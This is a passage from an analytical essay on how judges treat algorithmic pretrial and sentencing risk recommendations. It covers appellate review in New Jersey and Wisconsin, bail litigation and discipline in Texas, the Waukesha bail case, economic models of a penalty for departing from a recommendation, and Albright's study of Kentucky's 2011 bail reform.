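The New Jersey Supreme Court chose to defer to trial judges' detention decisions. It cited the word "may" in the statute, a long history of deference on bail, and the experience trial judges were gaining. Prosecutors had filed 7,824 detention motions in the first half of 2017. The Appellate Division had also reasoned that frequent second-guessing would encourage weak appeals and slow down criminal cases. In a 2020 case, the Appellate Division accepted that it had to defer to a trial judge's findings of fact even when it could assess the evidence just as well.

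### Releasing C.W. without an explanation

C.W. was 20 when prosecutors charged him with attempting to sexually assault an 11-year-old girl who lived about 100 feet away. His scores on the PSA were low, partly because it does not count juvenile records. When he was 14 or younger, he committed acts that a court treated as attempted sexual assault, and he later spent time in a juvenile facility for violating probation. A separate assessment for sex offenders had placed him in the highest risk tier.

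Pretrial staff recommended against release, but the document also listed conditions to impose "if released". The judge ordered home detention with electronic monitoring. He mentioned C.W.'s ties to the area, the low scores and, briefly, the juvenile record. Later that day he tightened the conditions after learning how close the girl lived.

When the prosecutor asked to appeal, the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the judge to provide the written explanation the statute requires. His statement two days later repeated the low scores but did not mention the recommendation against release. Defence lawyers argued that such a recommendation was practically automatic in sexual assault cases. The appellate court answered that a judge must explain a departure even if a computer generates the recommendation automatically.

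The court faulted the judge for departing from the recommendation without giving reasons, and it was equally critical of his use of the scores, on which he may have relied too heavily. The scores provided little information about C.W. because they did not count his juvenile record, and a person held in a juvenile facility for several years has had few opportunities to miss court. The judge also failed to explain why that record and the sex-offender assessment did not change his decision.

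The prosecutor wanted the appellate court to order detention, and the defence wanted it to uphold the release. The court instead sent the case back for a new decision with a fuller record, and left C.W. at home under the existing conditions in the meantime. He had been on release for almost two months, but the court did not discuss how he had behaved. It applied process accountability, judging the decision on what the trial judge had known and explained.

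### Detaining S.N. as recommended

S.N. was a 50-year-old man accused of repeatedly sexually assaulting his stepdaughter five years earlier. He had a job, no criminal record and the lowest possible score on both scales. The document still recommended against release, and the trial judge detained him, giving great weight to the seriousness of the charge, his dual American and Canadian citizenship, and the recommendation itself.

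The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the trial judge had abused her discretion. S.N. had lived in New Jersey for almost his entire life. He had no contact with his biological mother in Canada and did not know where she lived, so his citizenship was poor evidence that he would flee. The prosecutor had claimed that S.N. might put pressure on the victim but offered no evidence that he had ever tried. The only remaining ground for detention was the charge, which the legislature had not included among the crimes for which judges should presume detention. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to set conditions of release.

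Following the recommendation did not protect the judge on appeal, because she had based her decision almost entirely on the charge. A judge who copies the Decision Making Framework's result could easily make the same error, since the framework also recommends against release for certain charges.

### Travis and the limits of a recommendation

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem more directly in Travis's case. Travis had no criminal record, but his first-degree robbery charge was enough for a recommendation against release. A court rule at the time allowed judges to treat such a recommendation as sufficient evidence for detention. Travis argued that the rule effectively replaced the presumption of release with a presumption of detention.

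The New Jersey Supreme Court decided the general question because it would keep coming up, even though the defendant's guilty plea had ended the dispute over his own detention. It held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or carries a life sentence. Otherwise, the framework would create presumptions of detention that the legislature had not. The court removed the disputed wording from the rule. Judges may still rely heavily on a recommendation, as long as they weigh it with the other evidence.

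Few people already in jail could benefit. Four weeks later, New Jersey Courts (2018) issued procedures that let defendants ask to reopen a detention order only if the judge had relied solely on a recommendation of this kind. If the judge had given any other reason, such as the strength of the evidence, the order stood. Travis's judge had given several other reasons, and the Supreme Court described his case as a close call.

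Justice Barry Albin agreed with the ruling but said it left a problem in place. The legislature presumes release for a person charged with first-degree robbery, while the framework recommends detention. A judge who follows the legislature's presumption and releases the defendant must therefore explain in writing why they departed from the framework. Albin hoped the court would revise the framework. Low scores and recommendations still conflicted in a 2023 appeal before the New Jersey Appellate Division, where the defendant had scores of 2 and 1 but a recommendation against release because of gun charges.

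### Correcting a score in Mercedes's case

Police arrested Jonathan Mercedes on August 4, 2017, for shooting another driver in the leg a month earlier. They also found 349 bags of heroin in the car he was driving. Pretrial staff prepared one assessment for the shooting and another for the drugs, and recommended against release in both. The judge released him with regular monitoring, and the Appellate Division upheld the decision.

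One of the judge's reasons was that the drug assessment looked wrong. It counted the shooting as a charge already pending at the time of the drug offence, which raised Mercedes's new-arrest score. But Mercedes had not yet been arrested for the shooting or given a court date, so it seemed unfair to treat him like someone who had committed a new crime while on release. The judge did not have the official definition of a pending charge, but the New Jersey Supreme Court found that he was right. The mistake may have been due to a clerical error, because the drug complaint dated the arrest four days too late.

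The judge's departure was therefore partly a correction, because he had examined the facts used to produce the score and found that one was false. An appellate court that asked only whether he had followed the recommendation would have missed this.

Other parts of his reasoning were weaker. He counted two drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day, although the offences were almost a month apart. He appeared to give little weight to nine missed court dates. He doubted the identification of Mercedes as the gunman without explaining why. He also discounted the drug evidence because he questioned an informant's reliability, an issue that would normally come up later in the case.

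The Supreme Court thought that several factors clearly favoured detention. But because it was reviewing for abuse of discretion, it could not substitute its own judgment, so it sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider without these errors. It kept his order releasing Mercedes on hold, more than eight months after he had issued it, even though the appeal had not established that the release was wrong.

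### Reversal for a departure alone

None of these New Jersey rulings overturned a judge's decision merely because it departed from a recommendation. Such reversals should be rare, since the law leaves judges free to reject recommendations. C.W.'s judge had to reconsider because he had not explained the release and had an incomplete record. Mercedes's judge had to reconsider because of how he had treated the evidence and the criminal record. The Supreme Court overturned only one decision outright, that of S.N.'s judge, who had followed the recommendation.

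These opinions cannot show what proportion of departures survive an appeal, because few disputes lead to a published opinion. New Jersey judges held 14,016 detention hearings in 2017 and ordered detention in 8,043 (57.4 percent), but these figures do not show how often the judges departed.

Later rulings show that a judge's decision to detain or release a defendant is still hard to overturn. In 2019 New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed two detention orders, but the state Supreme Court reinstated both in short rulings, *State v. Dixon* (2019) and *State v. Rodriguez*. It found in each case that the trial judge had not abused his or her discretion. Prosecutors face the same obstacle. In 2022 the Appellate Division upheld a judge's refusal to detain Frank Crusen, again because it found no abuse of discretion.

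The New Jersey Appellate Division (2024) was still applying the standard from *S.N.* in October 2024, when it upheld a detention order. It noted that the judge had given adequate written reasons, and it treated the PSA's violence flag as support for the decision. The flag is modest evidence by itself. According to a statement by 27 researchers, quoted by Adler and colleagues, 92 percent of people with a flag in the data used to build the PSA were not arrested for a violent crime, compared with 98 percent of people without one. The violent arrest rate was therefore four times as high among people with a flag.

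### Relying on a score in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered what a judge must do when relying on a risk score at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when explaining why Loomis should not receive probation.

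Loomis argued on three grounds that the sentence violated his right to due process. The company kept its formula secret, so he could not check how it had calculated his score. The tool compared him with groups of past offenders, though he was entitled to an individual sentence. It also took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence, because the judge had independent reasons for it.

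But the court also barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include the score must warn judges about its weaknesses, including that its formula is secret and that research suggests it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

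New Jersey asks judges to explain why they rejected a recommendation, whereas *Loomis* requires Wisconsin judges to show that their sentence does not depend on the score. The Wisconsin requirement may be easy to meet on paper. A judge who is swayed mainly by a high score can usually also cite a serious offence or a long record, and an appellate court cannot tell which reason decided the sentence. Still, the defendant can dispute the stated reasons, such as the claim that he drove the car in the shooting, in a way that he could not dispute a secret formula.

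### Departures as evidence against a bail system

An appeal usually concerns one decision, but *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2017) was a class action, so the court could look for patterns across many cases. Maranda ODonnell had been arrested in Houston for driving with an invalid licence and could not pay her $2,500 bail. She and others sued Harris County, on behalf of everyone in their position, over its treatment of people charged with misdemeanours.

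County staff interviewed people after arrest, calculated a risk score and recommended whether to release them on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. Magistrates known as hearing officers then set bail. Lee Rosenthal, the chief judge of the federal district court in Houston, found that the hearing officers often rejected recommendations for release and required money instead, usually the amount a standard schedule set for the charge.

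The magistrates' frequent, unexplained rejection of the staff's recommendations was evidence against the county's claim that they were making individual decisions. A magistrate may have a good reason to reject one recommendation, and an appellate court reviewing that case for abuse of discretion might well uphold the decision. But individual reasons are a much less plausible explanation when magistrates reject recommendations in case after case, keep choosing the amount in the schedule, and hold hearings that last only a minute or two.

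Rosenthal concluded that the county was probably violating the constitutional rights to due process and equal protection by jailing people who would have gone free if they could have paid. She ordered the county to change its practices while the lawsuit continued. In 2018 the regional federal appeals court largely agreed with her reasoning but required a narrower order.

The high rate of departures in Harris County mattered because there was also evidence that magistrates followed the bail schedule and did not properly consider whether people could pay. The rate alone did not make the system unlawful. The median Kentucky judge also rejected most recommendations for release without money bail. Rosenthal's order addressed the bail system and did not punish individual magistrates, though the state's judicial conduct commission later disciplined some of them.

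## Discipline, elections and automated alerts for judges

Judges can face consequences for decisions that nobody appeals. A disciplinary commission can sanction them, a chief judge can move them to other work, local reporters can track the people they release, and voters can remove elected judges. This scrutiny usually starts with a crime committed after a release or with a judge's habits across many cases, and often gives little attention to whether the judge departed from a score.

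### Discipline for refusing release by rule

After a review in December 2017, the Texas State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which investigates complaints against judges, publicly admonished three of the Harris County hearing officers whose bail decisions were challenged in *ODonnell*: Eric Hagstette, Jill Wallace and Joseph Licata. They had strictly followed other judges' instructions not to grant personal bonds. According to the commission's *Public Admonition and Order of Additional Education* for Hagstette, this violated his duty to consider every type of bond the law allowed.

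Texas law and the county's rules left the choice to the hearing officer. But the judges who gave the instructions also helped decide whether the hearing officers kept their jobs. A retired hearing officer had written in an e-mail that granting a personal bond in a district court case "would probably get you fired". Hagstette testified that he probably could have acted differently under the law, but did not know whether doing so would have been good for his career. Wallace told the State Commission on Judicial Conduct, "I'm not a policy maker".

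The commission treated this pressure as a mitigating factor and ordered each of them to spend four hours with a mentor. A Texas appeals court later upheld all three admonitions, Courthouse News' *Bail Practices* reported.

The commission disciplined the hearing officers for failing to exercise discretion, not for the outcomes of their decisions or for departing from a risk score. The orders do not identify a defendant who should have been released, and they do not mention a risk score, although county staff calculated one. A hearing officer who seriously considered a personal bond and then refused it against the staff's recommendation would not have committed this violation. The commission's reasoning could also apply to a magistrate who always followed a score's recommendation, since that magistrate would not be exercising discretion either.

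The commission then investigated the judges who had given the instructions. The Houston Chronicle had obtained memos and notes showing a decade of orders to deny no-cash bail, and its reporting prompted the investigation in February 2018, according to Texas Monitor's *State panel admonishes Harris County judges for denying no-cost bail*. In August 2019 the commission admonished 11 current and former district judges. Their lawyer said the commission had misunderstood the law and that they would appeal.

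By then, eight of the 11 had lost their seats or decided not to run again. An Associated Press story published in the Jamaica Gleaner, *11 Texas judges broke law by denying free bail* (2019), does not say whether bail was a factor. One former judge, Michael McSpadden, defended his instructions by saying that, as the elected judge, he wanted to decide on free bonds in felony cases himself. A blanket ban would also have protected him from blame if someone released by a hearing officer then committed a serious crime, though he did not give that as his reason.

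### The Waukesha parade attack

In November 2021, prosecutors in Milwaukee charged Darrell Brooks with several offences after a woman said he had punched her and run her over. He was already on bail in a 2020 case, in which prosecutors accused him of shooting at his nephew. His bail had started at $10,000, but the court reduced it to $500 when it could not give him the speedy trial he had asked for.

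The prosecutor in the new case requested bail of $1,000, and Cedric Cornwall, the court commissioner at Brooks's first appearance, set that amount on November 5. Brooks's mother paid it six days later. He left custody on November 16, after a child support hearing in neighbouring Waukesha County. On November 21 he drove an SUV through Waukesha's Christmas parade, killing six people and injuring more than 60.

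JusticePoint, a nonprofit that Milwaukee County pays to assess defendants, completed a Public Safety Assessment for Brooks on the day of the bail hearing. The form scored his risk of missing court at 4 out of 6 and his risk of a new arrest at 6 out of 6, and it included a violence flag (Humrich-Sexton, *Milwaukee County Pretrial Risk Assessment Report*, 2021). NBC26's *Waukesha suspect’s assessment peppered with red flags* (2021) reported that he had a pending charge, at least three violent convictions and a previous sentence to incarceration. The assessment also noted an untreated serious and persistent illness.

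District attorney John Chisholm told county officials that the prosecutor never saw these results. She was young and overworked, with a jury trial under way and about two dozen other felony cases to review. According to his account in WPR's *‘There are no excuses’*, the assessment was not in the computer, so she looked at the earlier $500 bail and doubled it. FOX6 News' *Darrell Brooks trial* gives a less sympathetic version, in which she failed to look at the assessment because she had too many other cases.

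It is also unclear whether Cornwall read it. Chisholm told the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel that the commissioner should have had access to it, according to the Badger Institute's *Pretrial risk assessment should be expanded, not scrapped, advocates say*. FOX6 asked for a transcript of the hearing and learned that "technical issues" had left the court without a recording, so nobody can now check what Cornwall knew or what reasons he gave.

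### Whether the $1,000 bail was a departure

The bail conditions in the Brooks case may have been the kind the risk assessment recommended, although many people remember the case as one in which a court ignored a risk score. The assessment recommended "Level 5 Financial", meaning a level of supervision combined with money bail. Brooks received money bail, and his release also depended on supervision by JusticePoint, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. The assessment form appears to give no dollar amount, so any departure was in the low amount Cornwall set.

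The day after the attack, Chisholm said his office's $1,000 request was inappropriately low for the charges and inconsistent with the risk assessment (Chisholm, 2021, in *Milwaukee DA Chisholm*). The prosecutor had chosen the amount without using the assessment, so on his account she did not weigh the score and reject it. A rule requiring written reasons for departures would have helped only if the system had first made sure that she saw the score.

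State law further complicates the criticism. Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin debates cash bail changes in wake of Waukesha parade tragedy* (2022) explains that, at the time, the state's constitution allowed courts to use cash bail only to make sure a defendant returned to court. A judge could consider public safety when choosing other conditions, such as an ankle monitor, but not when setting the amount. The score of 4 for missing court was therefore legally relevant to the $1,000 bail, but the more alarming 6 for a new arrest and the violence flag were not.

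In practice, Wisconsin judges often set high bail for serious charges, reasoning that someone facing a long prison sentence is more likely to flee. Cornwall could have used that argument to justify much higher bail. After the attack, legislators revived a proposal to let judges consider public safety when setting bail, and voters approved a constitutional amendment in April 2023.

### Who took the blame

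Most of the public anger was directed at Chisholm, an elected prosecutor who had long argued against cash bail. The New York Post attacked him as a "Woke DA", and conservative commentators called for him to resign or for Governor Tony Evers to remove him. A group of county taxpayers filed a formal complaint seeking his removal. A lawyer hired by the Evers administration found that the complaint had technical defects and alleged no facts showing that Chisholm had neglected his duties, and Evers took no action. The case was still an election issue in September 2022, when PolitiFact examined whether Senate candidate Mandela Barnes's plan to end cash bail would have kept Brooks in jail.

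Soon after the attack, Chief Judge Mary Triggiano moved Cornwall indefinitely to non-criminal cases. In an interview reprinted in Law Officer's *Milwaukee commissioner who reduced Darrell Brooks’ Bail removed from criminal court* (2021), she called this the most prudent step under the circumstances and said she could not discuss discipline. She also described him as conscientious and said she had never received a complaint about him.

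Albright suggests that judges face less severe consequences for a visible mistake when they have followed a recommendation. Cornwall had followed the prosecutor's recommendation, and although much of the blame went to the prosecutor's office, he still lost his criminal caseload.

Critics objected to both the decision and the outcome. Chisholm's objection to the amount would have been just as valid if Brooks had committed no new crime. But the reassignment, the complaint and the calls to resign came only after the killings, and the same bail would probably have attracted little notice without them. New violent crime is rare even among people with high scores. The Badger Institute cites a review by the MacIver Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that 17 of 556 high-risk Milwaukee defendants who made bail in 2017, or 3.1 percent, committed a new violent crime.

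### Reporters who track judges

FOX6 also reviewed 117 homicide and attempted homicide cases filed in Milwaukee County in 2021 and found that 25 of the defendants were already out on bail for another felony. At least six of those 25 had posted $1,000 or less, so Brooks was not the only person accused of serious violence after release on low bail. These figures do not measure how risky release is, because they leave out everyone who was released and not charged again.

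In September 2026, the Cincinnati television station WCPO examined bond decisions in Hamilton County, Ohio, and named the judges who made them. Viewers had asked the station to report what happened to suspects after their arrests. Fourteen municipal judges handle first appearances there, including in felony cases, and have considerable discretion over bonds.

Judge Samantha Silverstein's bail decisions came under scrutiny after two defendants were accused of new crimes. She had set a bond of $5,000, with 10 percent payable, for a man charged with assault in 2025 who had previously served four years in prison for armed robbery. Prosecutors later charged him with murdering a restaurant worker, and the worker's family and the restaurant's owner criticised the court. WCPO also found that another defendant, whom Silverstein had released without bail, was accused two weeks later of stabbing an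 83-year-old man with a screwdriver.

Judge R. Bernard Mundy faced criticism over decisions that had not led to any reported new crime. After a shooting at a music venue wounded nine people in March 2026, he set a $50,000 cash bond for one suspect, and Cincinnati's mayor called the decision "extremely concerning". The suspect then faced only one charge of felonious assault, and Mundy later said in court that the bond had to reflect that charge. A grand jury afterwards indicted the man for attempted murder and 18 counts of felonious assault. Someone who learned of the case after the indictment could easily judge the bond against charges that did not exist when Mundy set it.

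Risk scores played no visible role in these disputes. Fanon Rucker, a former judge of the court, said that judges may receive information about a defendant's job, home, criminal record, finances and ties outside the state, but he did not list a risk score. The critics objected to low bonds and did not accuse the judges of overriding a tool. Without the scores and recommendations, if there were any, a reader cannot tell whether a bond was more lenient than the tool recommended, stricter, or in line with it.

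Ohio's judges are elected, so this kind of coverage can affect their careers. It also pushes them mainly toward detention. A crime by a released defendant gives reporters a victim, a date and a judge's name, but if a judge jails someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, no later event reveals the mistake. Silverstein and Mundy both declined to explain their decisions to WCPO, which left viewers to assess them largely by the bond amount and what happened next.

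### Automated alerts in Chinese courts

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's proposed decision with earlier judgments in similar cases and issues an alert if the difference is too large. In a theft case, for example, it might flag a prison sentence much longer than other judges imposed for stealing a similar amount. The software measures consistency with past decisions, so an alert does not mean that the judge has misjudged the defendant's risk of reoffending.

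Local systems differ in how they define a similar case, how large a difference they allow, and whether the alert goes only to the judge or also to a supervisor. In 2015, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued rules that let senior judges ask for a report on a case that could conflict with earlier judgments. If they disagree with the proposed decision, they may refer the case to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee, but they may not change the result themselves.

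In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court said that artificial intelligence systems may only assist judges, who make the decisions and remain responsible for them. A judge who receives an alert is formally free to keep the original sentence. But if a supervisor also sees the alert, the judge may have to defend the sentence to someone with influence over their career, and changing it may be easier. This scrutiny concerns only the departure, since it can take place before the court announces a judgment and before anyone knows what the defendant will do next.

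## How blame changes the decision

Some judges and loan officers follow a recommendation they disagree with because they would get into more trouble for a mistake made by departing from it than for one made by following it. They rarely admit this, so economists have modeled how fear of blame should affect decisions, then looked for the same pattern in court records. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who has both a recommendation and their own information, and who suffers an extra personal penalty for being wrong after departing from the recommendation.

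### The threshold without a recommendation

A judge deciding on bail can err by detaining someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, or by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Suppose a harmful release is four times as bad as a needless detention.

If the judge thinks the chance of harm is *p*, the expected loss is 4 × *p* from releasing the defendant and 1 × (1 − *p*) from detaining him. The two are equal when *p* is 1/(1+4), or 20 percent, so she should release anyone at or below 20 percent and detain anyone above it. For a defendant with a 15 percent risk, the expected loss is 0.60 from release and 0.85 from detention, so release is better.

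The same calculation works for loans. If a bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €19,000 on one that defaults, it should lend up to a default risk of 1/(1+19), or 5 percent.

### Adding a departure penalty

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and he commits a crime, she faces hostile headlines or a complaint, which adds 5 to her loss. This added loss is the departure penalty, and it applies only if she departs from the recommendation and the case turns out badly.

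Her threshold falls to 1/(1+4+5), or 10 percent. Releasing the defendant with a 15 percent risk now gives her an expected loss of 1.35 (9 × 0.15), while detaining him still gives her 0.85, so she detains him. Neither his risk nor the harm he might do to others has changed. Her decision is wrong by the standard she would apply if nobody were going to blame her.

A loan officer can make the equivalent mistake. If she treats the blame for a default on a low-side override as equivalent to a further €20,000 loss for the bank, her threshold falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. She then rejects an applicant whose default risk she estimates at 4 percent, although the bank would expect to profit from the loan.

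The penalty changes the judge's decision only for defendants whose risk falls between the old threshold and the new one. She still releases a defendant with a 5 percent risk, and she would have detained one with a 30 percent risk even without the penalty. The range between the thresholds grows with the penalty. At a penalty of 50, the threshold is below 2 percent, and she departs only when she is nearly certain that release is safe.

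Recommendations also influence judges because they contain information. A judge who learns that the algorithm recommends detention should usually raise her own estimate of the risk. The 15 percent in the example is her estimate after this increase. The penalty then makes her respond to the recommendation a second time, by lowering the risk she will accept when releasing someone.

### The private information that is lost

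Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 200 defendants, a quarter of whom would cause harm if released. From each defendant's answers in court, the judge can tell that 100 of them have a risk of 15 percent and the other 100 have a risk of 35 percent. The algorithm has no record of those answers, so this is the judge's private information.

| | 100 defendants at 15 percent | 100 defendants at 35 percent | Total cost to society |
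|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who faces no penalty | Releases them: 15 harmful releases, cost 60 | Detains them: 65 needless detentions, cost 65 | 125 |
| Judge who faces a penalty of 5 | Detains them: 85 needless detentions, cost 85 | Detains them: 65 needless detentions, cost 65 | 150 |

The judge who faces the penalty still knows which defendants are safer, but she no longer acts on that knowledge, so her decisions are the same as if she had held no hearings. A researcher studying whether hearings reveal anything the score misses would find 200 detentions and no sign that the judge knew which defendants were safer.

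In this example, the recommendation can make the outcome worse. Suppose the judge had already read the criminal records on which the algorithm relies, so its recommendation gave her no new information. She would have released the safer 100 without a recommendation, for a total loss of 125, but the recommendation and the penalty raise the loss to 150. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen, for example when the penalty is large and the algorithm has much less information than the person it advises.

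A penalty does not always do this much damage. In another of the paper's examples, the judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a release ends badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If an unnecessary detention counts as a loss of 1 and a harmful release as a loss of 4, a judge deciding alone has an average loss of 0.40 per defendant. The average falls to 0.20 if the algorithm recommends detention whenever its own number is above one half. Adding a penalty of 5 for harmful releases that depart from the recommendation raises the average only to about 0.21. The judge still does better with the recommendation and the penalty than with neither, because the algorithm adds so much new information.

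### Where the penalty comes from

Bad outcomes often lead to reviews, and a decision is harder to defend if it departed from the risk score. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a hiring manager, who can explain a poor hire more easily if the candidate did well on the pre-employment test. They also point to formal evaluations of American judges, in which evaluators are supposed to assess a judge's reasoning and ignore the outcome of the case. But evaluators may know the outcome, and this can affect how sound the reasoning looks to them. A review designed as process accountability can therefore become outcome accountability.

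The penalty for departing from a risk score is probably larger when the decision is more lenient than the score suggests than when it is stricter, because nobody sees how a detained defendant or a rejected job applicant would have turned out.

Giving judges a score without a recommendation may not remove the penalty, because a judge and her critics can still read a high score as advice to detain. In an extension of the model, the penalty grows with the score. If it equals 5 times the predicted risk, a score of 40 percent adds a penalty of 2 and puts the threshold for detention at about 14 percent, while a score of 80 percent adds 4 and puts it at about 11 percent. If a judge heard two defendants with these scores and put the risk of each at 12 percent, she would release the one with the lower score and detain the other.

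### Protection from blame

A recommendation to release can make a judge more lenient through a departure penalty or through protection from blame. With a departure penalty, she fears criticism for a needless detention that goes against the recommendation. With protection from blame, she expects less criticism for a harmful release because she can say that she followed the recommendation.

Suppose the judge faces a departure penalty of 1 for a needless detention. Her threshold rises from 20 percent to (1+1)/(1+1+4), or one third. Now suppose there is no penalty, but the recommendation reduces her personal loss from a harmful release from 4 to 2. Her threshold is 1/(1+2), which is also one third. In both cases, she starts releasing defendants with a 25 percent risk and continues to detain those with a 40 percent risk. A researcher who sees only the recommendations and decisions cannot tell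 whether the penalty or the smaller loss changed her threshold.

Two explanations that do not involve blame produce the same threshold, as the table shows.

| What the recommendation to release changes | Calculation | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/(1+4) | 20 percent |
| Adds a departure penalty of 1 for a needless detention | (1+1)/(1+1+4) | 33 percent |
| Reduces the blame for a harmful release by 2 | 1/(1+2) | 33 percent |
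| Makes release the default, and losses compared with the default feel twice as bad | (1+1)/(1+1+4) | 33 percent |
| Adds a nuisance cost of two thirds to any departure | (1+⅔)/(1+4) | 33 percent |

The default effect comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses matter more to people than gains of the same size. The judge compares each possible result with what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation. A needless detention then counts as a loss, and so counts twice as much, even if nobody else finds out about it. The nuisance cost is the trouble of departing from the recommendation, such as filling in a form, and she bears it whether or not she turns out to be right.

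Judges have reason to welcome a tool that protects them from blame and to resent one that penalizes them for departing from it, because protection leaves them better off than before the recommendation existed and a penalty leaves them worse off. To find out which they face, a researcher would have to observe the blame itself, for example by comparing what happens to judges after harmful releases that a recommendation supported and after those that it did not. Protection is more plausible when the recommendation is to release, because a harmful release is easy to see and a needless detention is not.

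Protection from blame can also correct an existing bias. In the example, a threshold of one third is too lenient if the true costs are 1 and 4. But suppose the judge had feared the newspapers so much that a harmful release cost her 9, and her threshold was therefore 10 percent. A recommendation that reduced that cost by 5 would raise her threshold to 20 percent, the right level. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that pressure to follow recommendations may improve decisions if the decision-maker weighs the mistakes differently from the system's designer.

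### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Most courts introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky's judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the state began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright used this sequence to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone. Her 2025 paper covers about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, a period in which the state calculated risk the same way.

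Kentucky's tool was a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 meant moderate and 14 or more meant high. Judges heard only the level. The new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90 percent of cases. Judges had been granting that to only 32 percent of defendants. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

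If a recommendation affects judges only by informing them about risk, this one would have changed nothing, because judges could already learn a defendant's risk level. If it makes a bad outcome less damaging to the judge, judges would have set money bail less often for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and as often as before for high-risk ones.

Albright first compared these groups over time, using a method called difference-in-differences. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so any change in their treatment indicates what else was happening in Kentucky's courts. Compared with them, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, an increase of about 50 percent over the starting rate of 31 percent. The rate rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

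She then looked only at defendants near the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap had other causes, since defendants just above the line carried a "high risk" label and more of them had felony convictions. Both differences had existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one, a method called difference-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Defendants with 14 points avoided money bail 16 percent of the time, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

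Both estimates may be too high, because the law also required discussion of the risk level, and some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing it for the first time. To allow for this, Albright examined the line between low and moderate risk. Defendants on either side of it received the same recommendation, so the main difference was the label. Moving from "moderate" to "low" raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of these effects is about 0.8, so judges had probably been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After this correction, the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

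The 50 percent figure is therefore an upper bound for all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, while the 30 to 40 percent figure applies only to cases near the line between moderate and high risk. The lower figure also assumes that judges consulted the levels equally often at both lines, and that judges who had ignored the levels reacted to them like everyone else. The 80 percent figure is a rough estimate because the data include less than three months before the law took effect and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points is not statistically significant.

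A simpler check supports the main result. Albright looked separately at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of 0, meaning no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. A judge can see that such a person is low risk without a label. Two thirds of them avoided money bail before the law, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards.

Other research suggests that recommendations affect decisions. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole fall. She also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that when arithmetic errors in sentencing guidelines made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the errors affected the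 sentence the judge imposed.

### Whether blame explains the Kentucky result

The Kentucky study is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but much weaker evidence of why. Albright tested two theories, one in which recommendations only inform judges and one in which they reduce the consequences judges face for mistakes. Her results fit the second better. But her data do not include complaints, news coverage or lost elections, so they cannot show that judges who followed the recommendation were blamed less when a release went wrong.

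A default effect could also explain these results. Once state law made release without money bail the normal decision, judges may have chosen it more often without thinking about their reputations. Experiments cited by McLaughlin and Spiess found that people follow an algorithm's advice more closely when they see it before forming their own view than when they see it after. The risk of blame should be the same in either order. Kentucky's judges heard the recommendation during the telephone call in which they set bail, so it could have shaped their first impression.

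The nuisance of giving a reason may also have discouraged departures, because the law required a reason only from judges who departed. Albright argues in her slides on the research that a judge could depart by saying a few words, without much administrative burden. A short phrase is unlikely to deter a judge who feels strongly about a case. But many bail decisions are close, and a slight inconvenience might decide them when a judge has only a few minutes for each call. Giving a reason aloud may also be uncomfortable, even when it takes no time.

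Information about risk may also have influenced judges more than the study suggests. A judge who saw a level of "moderate" knew that the defendant was riskier than some and safer than others, but not how often people at that level got into trouble. When the legislature recommended no money bail for moderate-risk defendants, a judge could reasonably have concluded that their risk was lower than she had assumed. This explanation works less well for misdemeanour defendants with a score of 0, whose low risk was already obvious. Some judges may simply have thought they ought to respect the legislature's policy.

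Some direct evidence supports the blame explanation, though it is mostly anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that New York City judges "routinely stated" that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Worry about public reaction would explain this, but the news might also have made the judges think that defendants in general were more dangerous.

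Judges' responses also varied with defendants' race. According to Albright's slides, 91.5 percent of Black defendants and 94.8 percent of white defendants would have avoided money bail if judges had always followed the recommendations. Only 36.7 percent and 46 percent did, a gap of 9.3 points instead of 3.3. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by 3.8 points for every 10-point increase in that share. Albright considered whether judges' experience, election contests or local crime rates could explain this, and suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less in some counties than in others. Racial bias among the judges could also produce this pattern.

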